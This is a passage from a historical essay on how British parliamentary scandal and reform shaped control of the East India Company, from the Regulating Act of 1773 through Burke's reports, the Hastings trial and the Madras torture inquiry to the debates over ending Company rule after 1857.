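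Anger at the nabobs did not guarantee support for the bill. Maccoby records that the opposition around Lord Rockingham allied with the Company and the City of London to try to resist it, and that City radicals joined in calling the government's legislation unconstitutional. Many people who disliked the Company disliked the idea of ministers overriding a charter even more. On the other side, Maccoby quotes a colonel who complained that the government had been too slow and said North would have deserved impeachment if he had delayed an inquiry any longer.

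Bowen explains the outcome in less purely financial terms than the cause. In his conclusion he writes that reform had replaced revenue among the government's priorities, and that North made a real attempt to face the responsibilities of ruling Bengal. These judgements are consistent if the first is about why the government acted and the second about what it tried to do. Even so, the reason he gives for reform is that without fundamental change Bengal would remain a "very fragile British asset". His book, *Revenue and Reform* (1991), describes ministers as taking on responsibility for India gradually and reluctantly.

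Parliament would probably still have passed an Act in 1773 if the public had never heard of the nabobs, because the Company could not pay its debts and had asked for a loan. The Act might well have been different, since a lender worried only about repayment would want control over the accounts and the dividend but would have less reason to make Company servants answer in court for taking bribes. If the Company had stayed solvent, Parliament would probably have held more hearings and perhaps in time passed a weaker law, though this is a guess because Burgoyne's committee was still working when the money ran out.

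### What the Act required, and why it worked badly

North had argued that the Crown would administer the territories better than the directors, whom UK Parliament quotes him as calling "incapable of governing", but he left the Company in possession. UK Parliament describes the arrangement as a lease, with the Company paying £40,000 every two years. That figure is doubtful because it is far below the £400,000 a year the Company had owed since 1767. The same account presents the loan as a trade for recognition of the state's ultimate authority, but that recognition was incomplete because the Act left open who owned Bengal.

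The Act set new rules for electing the Company's directors. The Company and the government chose between them the new governor-general and his four counsellors, who took over the whole civil and military government of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, including the revenue. Their authority over the Company's other bases extended to Bencoolen, a settlement on Sumatra. In theory, Company servants now had to obey English laws against bribery and corruption.

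One of the worst faults was in the voting rule. The governor-general and council had to follow the majority of those present, and the governor-general had a casting vote only in a tie, so any three counsellors could overrule him. Three of the four counsellors arrived from Britain in 1774 and voted together against Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, until one of them died in 1776. The rule was intended to stop one man from doing as he liked, but for two years it left Bengal with a governor-general who often could not govern. The quarrel became so bitter that in 1780 Hastings fought a duel with Philip Francis, one of the three.

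The legal clauses were no better. NJIT, an American university with a website on the early Calcutta court, calls the Act a collection of "exceptionally vague clauses" that did not settle the constitutional questions behind the legal crisis in Bengal. The Act separated the judges from the executive, although nobody had agreed which law applied to whom or how the Company's administrators stood in relation to Parliament. The new supreme court and the council both claimed authority over the same people, so they were bound to conflict.

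The Act gave ministers in London more influence over the Company, but they had no permanent body to oversee its government of India until the Board of Control was created. According to Bowen, North and his colleagues had meant the measures to be temporary.

Members of Parliament were also poorly placed to write anything better. Before 1772 few would have accepted that they had any part in making policy for India, and most remained ill-informed about events in Bengal even afterwards. Bowen does not accept lack of information as an excuse, because by then much had been printed about British activity in India, including evidence from Parliament's own inquiries.

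## What did Edmund Burke's campaigns achieve?

Edmund Burke lost his two biggest contests over India. In 1783 the House of Lords rejected a bill he had helped draft, and in 1795 it acquitted Warren Hastings, whom he had pursued for nine years. He had more success as an investigator, because his committee published so much about the Company's conduct that no ministry could easily go back to ignoring it. But his opponents wrote the law that Parliament then passed, and a costly war had already made a law of that kind likely.

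### Why Burke changed his mind

Burke sided with the Company in 1773, ten years before he argued that it was unfit to govern. According to the historian Michael Dodson (2007), he opposed the Regulating Act because he thought it interfered with commercial independence, and he had been at least a tacit supporter of Clive. He also belonged to Lord Rockingham's party, which had allied itself with the Company against North, so party loyalty may have influenced him as much as principle.

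*The Scandal of Empire* (Dirks, 2006), the book Dodson reviewed, explains the change largely by Burke's personal links with southern India after 1773. The most important was with William Burke, a close friend whom Edmund called his cousin, who went to Madras in 1777 and became an agent for the raja of Tanjore. The Company's troops had helped a neighbouring ruler, the nawab of Arcot, to seize the raja's lands, so Edmund was hearing about the Company from someone who worked for one of its victims. This gave him good information but also gave his enemies a reason to doubt his motives.

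In The Nation's *Empire as a Way of Life*, the historian Linda Colley stresses the loss of the American colonies, which she thinks "really concentrated minds", Burke's above all. But Burke was already working on India in 1781, before Britain had accepted that America was gone, so the loss probably does more to explain why other members began to listen than why he took up the subject.

Burke's work on India must also have changed him. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, he told the Commons that he had been "very deeply, though perhaps ineffectually, engaged" in inquiries into India for some years. By then he had probably read more of the Company's papers than anyone else in the House.

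### What the Select Committee found

The Commons set up the Select Committee in 1781 to look into the courts in Bengal, after the long quarrel between the Supreme Court and the council. The House later told it to consider how Britain should govern its Indian possessions and how to promote "the happiness of the native inhabitants". The preamble of 1773 had no similar phrase. A separate Committee of Secrecy under Henry Dundas, a Scottish lawyer and politician, investigated the Company's wars.

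Burke's committee worked mainly from the Company's own records, including its correspondence with Calcutta, and from the testimony of men who had returned from India. Its best-informed helper was Philip Francis, who came back in 1781, the year after Hastings wounded him in a duel. The committee printed one of Francis's plans in its Sixth Report. Francis loathed Hastings and wanted his job, but the most damaging passages in the reports come from Hastings's own letters and minutes, which Francis could point out to the committee.

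Burke wrote the two most important reports, the Ninth and the Eleventh, which open *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. 08*. He began the Ninth, dated 25 June 1783, by saying that members found the Company's technical terms, and the Indian names of people, offices and kinds of land, so tiring that they despaired of understanding India and were easily persuaded to leave it in obscurity. He therefore promised to write plainly. His complaint is consistent with Bowen's point that much about Bengal was already in print by 1773, since members could have the papers and still not read them.

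In the report, Burke then explained why the Regulating Act had failed, taking its main aims one by one. He thought Parliament had based the Act on general ideas of good government and paid too little attention to its own committees' findings.

| What Parliament intended in 1773 | What Burke reported in 1783 |
|---|---|
| Richer shareholders would guard the Company's long-term interests | Returning servants bought the larger holdings and used the votes to protect offenders |
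| The directors would have firmer control of their servants | The directors could neither choose nor remove the men they were supposed to command, and their orders went ignored |
| A Supreme Court would protect Indians from British subjects | Nobody had laid down the rules by which the court was to judge |
| A council in Bengal would oversee the other settlements | It had large, ill-defined powers, and the only rule given to it was to obey the directors |
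| Ministers would read the Company's letters and warn Parliament | Ministers' inspection failed, and even they knew little of how Bengal was being ruined |

Burke's cleverest argument was that richer shareholders could not be relied on to punish misconduct. The Act had raised the stake needed for a vote from £500 to £1,000 and given bigger holders extra votes, up to four for £10,000. Parliament assumed that people with more money in the Company would punish misconduct that lowered the value of their stock. Burke replied that misconduct usually raised the Company's income at first, because a governor who squeezed a province or plundered a neighbour could send home more revenue and goods, and the damage would appear only later. A share also gave its owner influence over thousands of jobs and contracts, so people would pay well over its commercial value to get the vote, and the men best able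 to pay had made their fortunes by these same offences. Voting was secret, so nobody could hold them to account for how they voted.

In May 1782, for example, the Commons had resolved that the directors ought to recall Hastings. The directors were ready to do so, but the shareholders overruled them. Burke called this "open defiance" of the House.

The report argued that Bengal was paying a tribute that looked like trade. Before 1765 the Company had sent silver to India to buy goods, as much as £680,000 in some years. After that it bought them with Bengal's taxes, and these purchases, which it called the Investment, rose from about £500,000 in 1766 to at least £1 million a year in the four years ending in 1780. The Company kept them up through the famine. Burke concluded that Bengal suffered "an annual plunder" of £1.2 million. That was the upper end of his estimate, and according to a footnote,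 about £100,000 a year of British exports should be subtracted from the lower figure of £1 million. He also gave little credit for the cost of governing and defending Bengal, which British writers would have counted as a service. It is still hard to dispute that wealth flowed from Bengal to Britain, because the accounts were the Company's own.

People in Britain had mistaken Bengal's loss for success. Large fleets came home every year full of valuable goods, and the public reasonably supposed that a country with so much to export must be doing well. Directors wanted good sales to support the dividend, and ministers wanted the Company's yearly payment to the state. Burke wrote that whenever India came before Parliament in these years, the only question that mattered was how much money the state could take. He was accusing the same Parliament that would have to pass the reform. He thought no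 new law would work while Britain put profit from Bengal ahead of the prosperity of Bengalis.

Burke turned to Hastings himself in the Eleventh Report, dated 18 November 1783, on the subject of presents. The Regulating Act had forbidden Company servants to take gifts from Indians. In June 1780 Hastings wanted to continue a campaign against the Marathas, a confederacy of states in western and central India, but his colleagues objected to the cost. He offered about £23,000 towards it and begged them to accept the money, which he said was already deposited with the sub-treasurer. In November he wrote to the directors that the money was not his own, that he had no right to it, and that he had taken it only to use it for the Company, but he did not explain where it had come from. Burke observed that nobody would beg the Company to accept its own money.

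The committee searched the treasury accounts for the payment and did not find it. Burke offered four possible reasons: Hastings had never paid it in, the sub-treasurer took large deposits without recording them, the books were unreliable, or the Company's men in Calcutta did not send faithful copies to Europe. He thought the first, a false statement by Hastings, would be the least alarming, since any of the others would make it impossible to check anything from London.

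In Hastings's defence, he had reported the money himself. But the directors called the affair "extraordinary and mysterious" in January 1782, and further letters from Hastings did not clear it up. When Burke's committee reported, nearly three and a half years after the offer, it still did not know who had given Hastings the money.

Indians who knew about such payments had good reason to keep quiet. Burke noted that inquiries had uncovered much corruption in 1775 but almost none for several years afterwards, and suggested that the "calamities" of the first informants had discouraged others. The best known of these first informants was Nandakumar, a Bengali official who had accused Hastings of taking bribes. The Supreme Court convicted Nandakumar of forgery, and he was hanged in August 1775.

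### How the anger turned against Fox's bill

On the day the Eleventh Report came out, Charles James Fox introduced an India bill in the Commons. Fox led the government jointly with Lord North, his bitter enemy until a few months earlier. *Substance of the speech of the Right Honourable Charles James Fox* gives the bill's purpose as "vesting the affairs of the East-India Company in the hands of certain commissioners". Seven commissioners in London would take over the directors' powers, including appointments in India. The bill named them and gave them four years in office, during which the king could not dismiss them as he could a minister.

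Burke's speech of 1 December was the main defence of the bill's principle. Opponents said Parliament had no business seizing powers the Company held by charter. Burke answered that the Company's charter did not deserve the same reverence as Magna Carta, because Magna Carta restrained power while the Company's charter created power and a monopoly. He argued that anyone who held political power over other people held it in trust for their benefit and had to answer for it. Because Parliament had sold the Company its powers, he said, it was responsible for how the Company used them.

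Burke argued that Parliament could cancel a charter only if the interests at stake were great and the abuse was great, habitual and incurable by the body that committed it. The last condition separated his position in 1783 from his position in 1773, and the Ninth Report had supplied the evidence for it. If returned Company servants controlled the shareholders, and the shareholders could overrule the directors, the Company would never reform itself.

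The Commons passed the bill by a large majority. Outside the Commons, much of the public was angrier with Fox than with the Company. Towns, boroughs, colleges and the Bank of England all held charters, and people who cared nothing for the Company's directors could imagine ministers taking away their own rights next. William Pitt the Younger told the Commons that necessity was "the plea for every infringement of human freedom". The Company paid barristers to fight the bill.

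Patronage, the power to hand out paid posts, worried people even more. All seven commissioners were friends of the government, and one was North's eldest son. Opponents thought Fox would use the Company's jobs to buy a majority that neither the king nor the voters could remove. The old fear that nabobs would corrupt Parliament with Indian money had become a fear that a minister would do so. The caricaturist James Sayers drew Fox as "Carlo Khan", an eastern potentate riding to the Company's headquarters on an elephant with North's face, while Burke walked ahead blowing a trumpet. Fox is supposed to have said that the print did him more harm than the debates.

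George III hated the coalition and used his influence to defeat the bill. He let it be known through Lord Temple that he would count any peer who voted for it as an enemy, and on 17 December the Lords rejected it by 95 votes to 76. The king dismissed Fox and North the next day and made Pitt prime minister. Towns and counties then sent the king addresses of thanks, and Pitt easily won the general election of spring 1784. A defender of the bill complained that everyone had misrepresented it without examining it.

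The election was about more than India. Many voters disliked the coalition as an unprincipled bargain, and the king's influence mattered a great deal in any election. Still, the episode counts against the idea that outrage leads to control. Burke had the best evidence yet assembled against the Company, and his side suffered the heaviest election defeat of its generation, partly because voters were more afraid of the proposed regulators than of the Company.

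### What Pitt's India Act changed

Pitt had never said the Company should be left alone. He had noticed which parts of Fox's bill frightened people, and his own Act became law on 13 August 1784. The table compares Fox's bill with Pitt's Act.

| | Fox's bill, 1783 | Pitt's Act, 1784 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Seven commissioners named in the bill | A Board of Control of up to six privy counsellors, including a secretary of state and the chancellor of the exchequer |
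| Their term | Four years, even if the government fell | They changed with the government |
| The directors | Lost their powers to the commissioners | Stayed, but took orders from the Board on government, war and revenue |
| Jobs in India | Filled by the commissioners | Filled by the directors, though the Crown could recall senior men |
| Trade | Run by assistants under the commissioners | Left to the Company |

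History Home's *1784 India Act* describes the Act's basic principle as separating trading from ruling. The Company kept its name, its ships and most of its jobs, so Pitt could say he had respected the charter, while ministers gained control of policy. According to Fox's supporters, some who had fought Fox's bill soon admitted that Pitt's was very similar. Pitt's went further in one respect, because it gave a board of ministers a more permanent hold on India than Fox's would have given seven men appointed for four years.

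The Act also had provisions aimed at the nabobs. Company servants who came home had to deliver inventories of their estates and effects, so that the authorities could see how much they had made. Parliament also created a special court in Britain, with members from both Houses, to try offences committed in India. The king's speech at the end of the session, printed in The Gazette, predicted "the happiest" effects from this court and the new arrangements for governing India.

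Neither provision achieved much. The special court seems never to have tried anybody, and Parliament repealed the clause on inventories in 1786, before it could reveal much about Indian fortunes. Parliament had created both provisions two years earlier to uncover private wrongdoing, when anger at the nabobs was high. By 1786 the public was no longer pressing the issue, but Company servants in India were still lobbying against having to account for their property. Modern rules that require companies to disclose their conduct face the same kind of pressure.

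Another clause declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". The clause restrained some governors-general for a while, but others found reasons to go to war.

The Board was a lasting change, and ministers ran it until 1858, but it did not always use its power as Burke would have wished. The nawab of Arcot owed enormous sums to Company servants at Madras, who had lent to him at high interest, and many of the loans were suspect. The 1784 Act called for an inquiry into them. The Board, with Dundas as its most active member, ordered payment from the nawab's revenues without holding the inquiry. James Mill, whose *History of British India* became the standard account in the nineteenth century, listed this as the Board's first notable act and described the Board as absorbing the power of the directors. Burke attacked the payment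 in February 1785 in one of his fiercest speeches, alleging that the creditors had secured it by helping Pitt in the election. The Commons refused to call for the papers.

Parliament would probably have passed something similar to the Act without Burke. In 1780 Haidar Ali, the ruler of Mysore, destroyed a Company army at Pollilur and threatened Madras, and the war wrecked the Company's finances. The Ninth Report records that in 1783 the Company was stopping its tax-funded purchases in Bengal altogether. As in 1773, debt and a request for relief brought the Company before Parliament. Dundas also had his own committee and proposals.

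Burke's reports influenced the debate. By 1784 both parties accepted that the 1773 settlement had failed and that directors and shareholders could not be trusted to supervise the Company's employees, which was the central finding of the Ninth Report. In Kingdon's terms, Burke was a policy entrepreneur whose proposal failed even though his diagnosis was accepted. His next campaign was against a person, and in it he faced no rival proposal.

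### The trial of Warren Hastings

Hastings landed in England in June 1785. The directors thanked him unanimously, the king received him, and he hoped for a peerage. He expected the attacks on him to be short. In April and May 1786 Burke presented the Commons with charges of "high crimes and misdemeanors". He sought an impeachment, a trial in which the Commons prosecutes and the Lords judge.

Burke brought 22 charges against Hastings, beginning with the Rohilla War of 1774, in which Hastings had hired out the Company's troops to help the ruler of Awadh conquer a neighbouring people. The two most famous charges concerned Benares and the begums of Awadh. In Benares, Hastings's growing demands for money from the raja, Chait Singh, had provoked a revolt. The begums were two princesses whose treasure Hastings had helped their own relative to seize. Other charges dealt with contracts and presents.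 The first six charges are in the same volume as the committee's reports, and the rest are in *Burke's Writings and Speeches, Volume the Ninth*.

Hastings was in some ways an odd choice of defendant. Colley, following Dirks, says that he was not notably corrupt, spoke Urdu fluently, admired Indian learning and wanted firmer control over the Company's men. Burke went after him because he was first in rank, and so, to Burke, the "captain-general in iniquity". A trial of Hastings could stand for a trial of the whole system, but there was a risk that the Lords would judge only the man.

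The Commons rejected the charge about the Rohilla War. Then, in June 1786, Pitt said that although he broadly supported Hastings, the punishment of the raja of Benares had been excessive, and the House accepted that charge by 119 votes to 79. Historians still argue about his reasons. The papers may have persuaded him, or he may have feared that the opposition would accuse him of shielding a criminal. Either way, the trial could not have gone ahead without the government's votes.

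The trial opened in Westminster Hall on 13 February 1788 before the Lords, the Commons, members of the royal family and spectators with tickets. Burke began his opening speech two days later and delivered it over four days. Hastings later said that for the first half hour he had felt he was the most culpable man on earth. That summer people reportedly paid up to fifty guineas for a seat to hear the playwright and politician Richard Brinsley Sheridan speak on the begums. Many of them treated it as a social event, much as they had treated Foote's comedy sixteen years earlier.

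Attention to Hastings's trial did not last. The Lords sat on fewer than 150 days in seven years, because they heard the case only when Parliament was meeting and had no more pressing business. The French Revolution began in 1789 and gave the newspapers a bigger story. Sheridan announced that he was heartily tired of the trial. Hastings's lawyers did not begin his defence until 1792 and were still presenting it in 1793.

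By March 1794 the Commons, worried about the trial's delay, had appointed a committee to explain it. Burke wrote the committee's report, which appears in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke* and largely blames the Lords and the judges for applying the strict rules of evidence of an ordinary criminal court. His complaint had some merit, because men who took bribes in Calcutta seldom left the kind of proof an English judge wanted. But the same rules protect innocent defendants, and a prosecution that depended on relaxing them was already struggling.

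The witnesses from India hurt the prosecution most. In April 1794 Lord Cornwallis, who had succeeded Hastings as governor-general, testified that Hastings was popular with Indians and that he had found no just cause to impeach his character. William Larkins, the Company's former accountant-general in Bengal, was supposed to reveal where the money had gone but instead defended Hastings's conduct. Both men were British officials speaking about a colleague, and the Lords did not hear from the cultivators and minor officials who might have known something different.

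The Lords acquitted Warren Hastings on 23 April 1795, as expected. A third of the peers who had attended the opening of the trial were dead, and only 29 of the rest had heard enough of the evidence to vote. The lord chancellor put sixteen questions to them. They voted unanimously for "not guilty" on most of the questions, and no more than six voted for guilt on any of them.

Hastings had spent about £71,000 on lawyers and was £70,000 in debt. The Company gave him a pension of £4,000 a year and a loan of £50,000. When he gave evidence to Parliament on Indian affairs many years later, members stood as a mark of respect.

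### Did the trial reform the empire or only its reputation?

Nicholas Dirks, an anthropologist and historian, thinks the trial did real harm. He sees scandal as central to how Britain acquired its empire. The prosecution failed, but Dirks argues that the impeachment let the British confront that scandal in public, blame it on a few individuals and come away believing that their rule was legitimate. From the 1790s, in his account, Britons stopped associating scandal with the Company and began to associate it with Indian customs such as the burning of widows. Dirks writes, in a passage Dodson quotes, that Burke made the debate an occasion for "the cleansing and regeneration of the imperial mission".

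The order of events supports part of this. In 1793, five years into Hastings's trial, Parliament renewed the Company's charter and left most of its monopoly in place. If the impeachment had been turning people against the Company, that would have been the obvious time for it to show. The speeches about Benares and the begums had apparently led people to blame Hastings and little else.

Dirks's causal claim is weaker. Dodson, who shares his hostility to empire, accepts that the trial helped to make British rule in India respectable, but thinks the change was already well under way because of Pitt's reforms and the challenge from France. Publishers Weekly, in a notice reproduced on the page for Dirks's book, says he argues that exposure at the trial persuaded the government to step in. That cannot be right, because the Board of Control was already in its fourth year when the trial opened. Maya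 Jasanoff, whose review appears on the same page, agrees with Dirks that the Company's empire went from morally doubtful to a moral mission, but she thinks the change took some seventy years, from the 1760s to the 1830s. The trial lasted seven years, so it can be only one cause of that change.

Colley makes a broader objection in The Nation, arguing that the Americans, Russians, Chinese and French were all seizing territory in the same period without a Hastings trial to ease their consciences, so the British "scarcely needed" one either. This shows that the trial was not necessary for expansion, but it could still have affected how the British thought about what they were doing, which is the more modest and more plausible version of Dirks's argument.

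Dodson points out that Dirks relied mainly on Burke's published speeches and on other historians, and seems not to have used the large collection of Hastings's papers in the British Library. Anyone who studies the trial mostly through Burke is likely to overestimate how much Burke's words mattered. Dirks may also be unfair to Burke's motives. He thinks Burke worried mainly that India would corrupt Britain, and Arnold thinks the same of critics of the famine. Another review of the book, Origins' *The Scandal of Empire*, similarly summarises the root of the scandal for Burke as private fortunes and only "at times" the harsh treatment of Indians. Dodson accepts that Burke feared corruption but thinks Dirks underestimates how much Burke wanted the law to protect Indians. The Ninth Report supports Dodson, because Burke wrote it about weavers, taxes and trade when a report about nabobs would have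 been easier.

A more favourable view is that the trial set a standard of conduct. Colley writes that it "seemed to establish a precedent" that even the most powerful Britons overseas would have to answer for injustice. Later governors-general knew that they could leave office with the Company's thanks and then spend ten years defending themselves. Dirks complains that such accounts reduce empire to bad management, and he singles out P. J. Marshall, who published a study of the impeachment in 1965, for treating Hastings and Burke as its real victims. Dodson thinks this criticism is misplaced, given when Marshall was writing.

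It is hard to find evidence that the standard changed how officials behaved. Conduct in Bengal did improve under Cornwallis, who paid officials properly and stopped them trading on their own account. But he went out in 1786, before the trial began, with the Board's backing and the power to overrule his council, which Hastings had always wanted but never had. Those changes would probably have reduced bribery even if nobody had prosecuted Hastings. Fear of a similar ordeal may have helped, though the warning was mixed because Hastings was acquitted and then given a pension.

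The precedent also faced a direct test within a few years. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered more of India than Hastings had, despite the 1784 clause against conquest, and forced the ruler of Awadh to give up about half his territory. James Paull, a merchant who had traded there, entered Parliament and brought charges against him in 1806. Fox was back in office by then and did not want to repeat the Hastings trial. Paull lost his seat, and in 1808 the Commons voted to approve Wellesley's conduct.

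## Why did the rebellion of 1857 end Company rule when earlier scandals had not?

The rebellion of 1857 ended Company rule because it made Britain fear losing India at a time when the Company had few powers left to defend. The earlier scandals were mostly about what the Company's men had done to Indians, but in 1857 rebels killed British soldiers, women and children, and the news reached Britain within weeks. Parliament took only about a year to abolish the Company's government, partly because it had already ended the Company's trade and given ministers final control over policy. The prime minister who first proposed the change said he was not blaming the Company.

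### How petitioners cut the Company back

Between 1813 and 1853, organised petitioners did more than scandal to reduce the Company's privileges. When its charter came up for renewal in 1813, the Company asked Parliament to continue the existing system, in a petition printed in the parliamentary record (Hansard). Merchants and manufacturers in towns such as Liverpool and Glasgow petitioned against this. They had lost customers in Europe to Napoleon's blockade and wanted to sell to India. Parliament opened the Indian trade to them but let the Company keep its monopoly on tea and on trade with China.

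Missionaries and their supporters also wanted easier access to India, which the Company had restricted because it feared that preaching would provoke unrest. William Wilberforce, who had led the campaign against the slave trade, helped organise more than 800 petitions on their behalf, and the Act of 1813 made it easier for missionaries to get licences. The campaign expressed plenty of moral anger, but mostly about Hindu customs and the Company's tolerance of them, which fits Dirks's account of where the British had come to see scandal.

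In 1833 Parliament opened the China trade to the merchants as well. The Company's shareholders did not suffer much, because Parliament guaranteed them a dividend of 10½ per cent a year out of Indian taxes. The Company later said that it had given up commercial assets worth more than £15 million in exchange. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister who moved to abolish the Company's government in 1858, thought Parliament should have taken away its political work, which had been under partial control since 1784, and left it as a trading company. Parliament took the trade instead, he said, because commercial matters often interest the British more than political ones (Hansard).

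By the 1840s the directors had lost much of their independence too. In an 1844 Commons debate, one speaker stressed how little power successive Acts had left them, according to Hansard. The Act of 1853 reduced their number from 24 to 18 and let the government choose six. It also ended the Company's fixed twenty-year term, so Parliament could now remove the Company at any time.

Some Indians had asked for Crown rule before the rebellion. In July 1855 Lord Albemarle gave the House of Lords a petition for it with 14,000 signatures from Madras. The petitioners complained of a salt monopoly, heavy land taxes and petty charges on trades, even on a barber's razor, and said that the 1853 Act had done nothing about them. The government's spokesman replied that the president of the Board of Control already had full power over India and was responsible to Parliament. According to Hansard, the Lords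 left the petition on the table.

### The Madras torture report

Albemarle would also soon have proof of a much worse abuse. In July 1854 Danby Seymour, an MP who had visited India, told the Commons that tax collectors in Madras used torture. The Times wrote of an "Indian Inquisition". The Company's directors ordered an inquiry, and by September the Madras government had appointed three commissioners, who distributed 40,000 notices in five Indian languages. According to Bhuwania's *Very wicked children*, 519 people complained in person, some from more than 300 miles away, and another 1,440 complained by letter. The commissioners reported in April 1855 that Indian revenue and police officers throughout the province used violence to collect taxes and extract confessions.

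The inquiry was impressively fast, but officials had known about the problem for decades. The chief criminal court in Madras had issued ten orders about forced confessions between 1806 and 1852, and the directors had written to Madras about torture in 1826. The governor replied that such acts were becoming rarer every day. Offenders had little to fear. Albemarle told the Lords in April 1856 that the courts in one district had convicted sixty officers between 1847 and 1853, apparently without one of them losing his job. In another case, a magistrate fined a collector five rupees for torturing fourteen weavers over a tax on their looms (Hansard).

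Albemarle blamed the Company because he thought the taxes were too high to collect by lawful means. His best evidence was that the commissioners had found torture for revenue comparatively unknown in the coastal districts of Canara and Malabar, where the land tax was light. His estimate of how much revenue torture brought in was weaker. One official expected his district to lose £10,000 to £15,000 a year if the torture stopped, and Albemarle extended that guess to the province's twenty districts to conclude that torture brought in £350,000 a year, or nearly 8 per cent of the revenue.

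The commissioners had blamed Indians instead. They wrote that torture was older than British rule, that ordinary people thought it right in criminal cases, and that European officers deserved no blame. Albemarle quoted several witnesses from the same report who said that Indians believed the government tolerated it. Bhuwania argues that the report mainly served to manage the issue by leaving out the colonial state's part in it. That seems right about the blame, but the commissioners also accepted that most of the complainants were telling the truth, which the government could easily have denied. Elliott, in *Torture, Taxes, and the Colonial State in Madras, c. 1800–1858*, thinks no British government openly admitted anything similar until 2012, when it accepted that colonial forces had tortured Kenyans in the 1950s.

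Ministers had their own reason not to condemn the Company. The Duke of Argyll, speaking for the government, told the Lords that the Board of Control had supervised the Company for decades, so censuring the Company meant censuring every government that had held that power. He also said that the parliamentary committees of 1853 had spent months listening to the Company's enemies without hearing any mention of torture. Lord Monteagle answered that ministers had stopped taking evidence early and rushed the law through. The Lords agreed to an amended version of Albemarle's motion, according to Hansard.

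The anger soon faded. On 22 May 1857 Lord Claud Hamilton asked the Commons what the government had done since the report. He said that Madras police had tortured people into confessing in 1,690 cases, and that the courts had later acquitted 890 of those people. Hansard records that other members tried to drown him out with cries of "Oh, oh!", and that Robert Vernon Smith, the president of the Board, said they were objecting to the occasion and not the subject. Six days later, also according to Hansard, Smith told Hamilton that there had been no similar commission for Bombay or Bengal.

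The report led to a reform of the Madras police, modelled on the Irish constabulary, but it did not change who governed. Bhuwania says the reform became the pattern for police reform throughout India. The rebellion had already begun when Hamilton spoke, but the news had not reached London.

### The rebellion and the British reaction

On 10 May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army, known as sepoys, mutinied at Meerut and marched to Delhi, where they proclaimed the elderly Mughal emperor their leader. Many believed that the grease on their new rifle cartridges contained cow or pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. The revolt spread across northern India and was strongest in Awadh, which the Company had annexed in 1856 and where many of the sepoys had their homes. Landowners, peasants and dispossessed princes joined it, but the Company's Madras and Bombay armies mostly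 stayed loyal. At Cawnpore, in July, rebels killed some two hundred British women and children they were holding prisoner. British forces retook Delhi in September and killed great numbers of Indians, many of whom had taken no part in the fighting. The fighting went on through 1858. The historian William Dalrymple writes in an essay for DT Next that hundreds of thousands of people died.

The first definite news reached London at the end of June, some seven weeks after Meerut, whereas readers in 1771 had learned of the Bengal famine only after the worst was over. Not everyone was alarmed at first. Ministers told Parliament that the price of government stock in Calcutta had not fallen, and that they hoped to hear by the next mail that the army had razed Delhi. The newspapers had already carried a paragraph about an earlier mutiny in one regiment, but Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservative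 opposition in the Commons, doubted that many people had read it. Officers were reported to have been away in the hills when their troops rose, and on 4 July The Leader, a London weekly, said that if the government had allowed this, it must have been badly advised and badly informed.

By the end of the summer the papers were full of reports of massacres. They printed letters from survivors, along with stories of rape and mutilation that later official inquiries often could not confirm. Many readers wanted revenge. When Lord Canning, the governor-general, tried to limit executions, the press mocked him as "Clemency Canning". On 22 August *Punch* published a full-page drawing of a British lion leaping on a Bengal tiger that stood over a woman and child.

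A week earlier the same magazine had attacked the Company with a drawing of its headquarters being blown from a cannon, along with its avarice, nepotism and misgovernment. British officers were using this punishment on mutineers. An open letter of January 1858, reproduced on The Victorian Web, was written in the Company's voice to John Bull, the figure who stood for England. The letter began "You are angry with me", and in it the Company accepted that its own soldiers had committed the atrocities.

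Nobody can measure how the anger divided, but more of it seems to have fallen on the rebels, and on Indians generally, than on the Company. In February 1858 the Company told Parliament that hatred of Indians had become indiscriminate, both in Britain and among the British in India, and gave this as a reason to delay any change of government. Those who blamed the Company could agree on abolishing it while disagreeing about what it had done wrong. Disraeli thought it had interfered too much with Indian religion and property, while many clergymen thought it had done too little to spread Christianity.

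### Disraeli's speech and Palmerston's bill

In a three-hour speech on 27 July 1857, Disraeli asked whether Britain faced a "military mutiny", which soldiers could deal with, or a "national revolt", which they could not. He believed it was a national revolt, and told the House that "the decline and fall of empires are not affairs of greased cartridges". He said that since about 1848 the government of India had annexed the lands of princes who died without natural heirs, disturbed people's titles to property, and given them reason to fear for their religion. In his account, this had made every influential class discontented, and the annexation of Awadh had then turned the army against the government as well.

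Disraeli's argument that there had been a conspiracy was weaker. He described villagers passing flat cakes from one headman to the next across Bengal, and soldiers passing a lotus flower through the regiments, but he had no evidence of what either meant. Vernon Smith replied that there was "not a tittle of evidence" of national discontent and that Indian princes were helping the British. He also noted that Disraeli had been in government for part of the period he was criticising. Smith underestimated the revolt, but he was right that most of the princes had stayed loyal.

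Disraeli's proposed remedy mattered more than his theory of the cakes. He wanted the Queen to send a royal commission to inquire into Indian grievances and to issue a proclamation promising to respect treaties, property and religion. He also wanted a closer relationship between Indians and "their real ruler and Sovereign", as he called her. However, he asked the House only for papers, according to Hansard's *Motion for Papers*, and did not propose to abolish the Company.

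Palmerston proposed ending Company rule on 12 February 1858. The Spectator reported that he based his case on the inconvenience of the existing arrangements, not on "any delinquency" by the Company. His main argument was that the Commons held ministers responsible for whatever happened in India, but the directors, who answered only to holders of Company stock, could recall a governor-general. An important despatch had to pass back and forth between the Board in Westminster and the Company's offices in the City, with each side altering it, before it could go to Calcutta. The Company even hired the ships that carried troops to India, which most members thought was the government's work.

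He explained the timing by comparing India with the Crimean War. People had long known that Britain's military departments were badly organised, but it took a war to make the government reform them. He also expected Indian princes to respect a queen far more than a company of merchants, and thought the change would be worth "a large reinforcement of troops".

Palmerston also had to address the fear of patronage that had helped to defeat Fox in 1783. The civil service had recruited by examination since 1853, so he had no civil posts to hand out. Appointments made in India would still be made there, and a council of eight, appointed for eight years, would share out places for young officers much as the directors had done.

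Thomas Baring, who presented the Company's case, asked what the Company had done wrong. He said that if it had obstructed the government during the rebellion, ministers should explain how, and if the Queen's name was worth so many troops, they should name a general or governor who thought so. This exposed a weakness in Palmerston's case, since he had given no example of the double government making the rebellion harder to suppress. But he did not need one if the public had already decided, and he told the House that, as far as he could judge, the nation had made up its mind.

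### Mill's defence of the Company

The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote the Company's petition. He had worked for the Company since he was seventeen, and his father had written the *History of British India*. According to The Victorian Web, Mill was by then the Company's examiner of Indian correspondence, a senior post in which he oversaw despatches. He also wrote the *Memorandum of the improvements in the administration of India*, which defended the Company's record over the previous thirty years.

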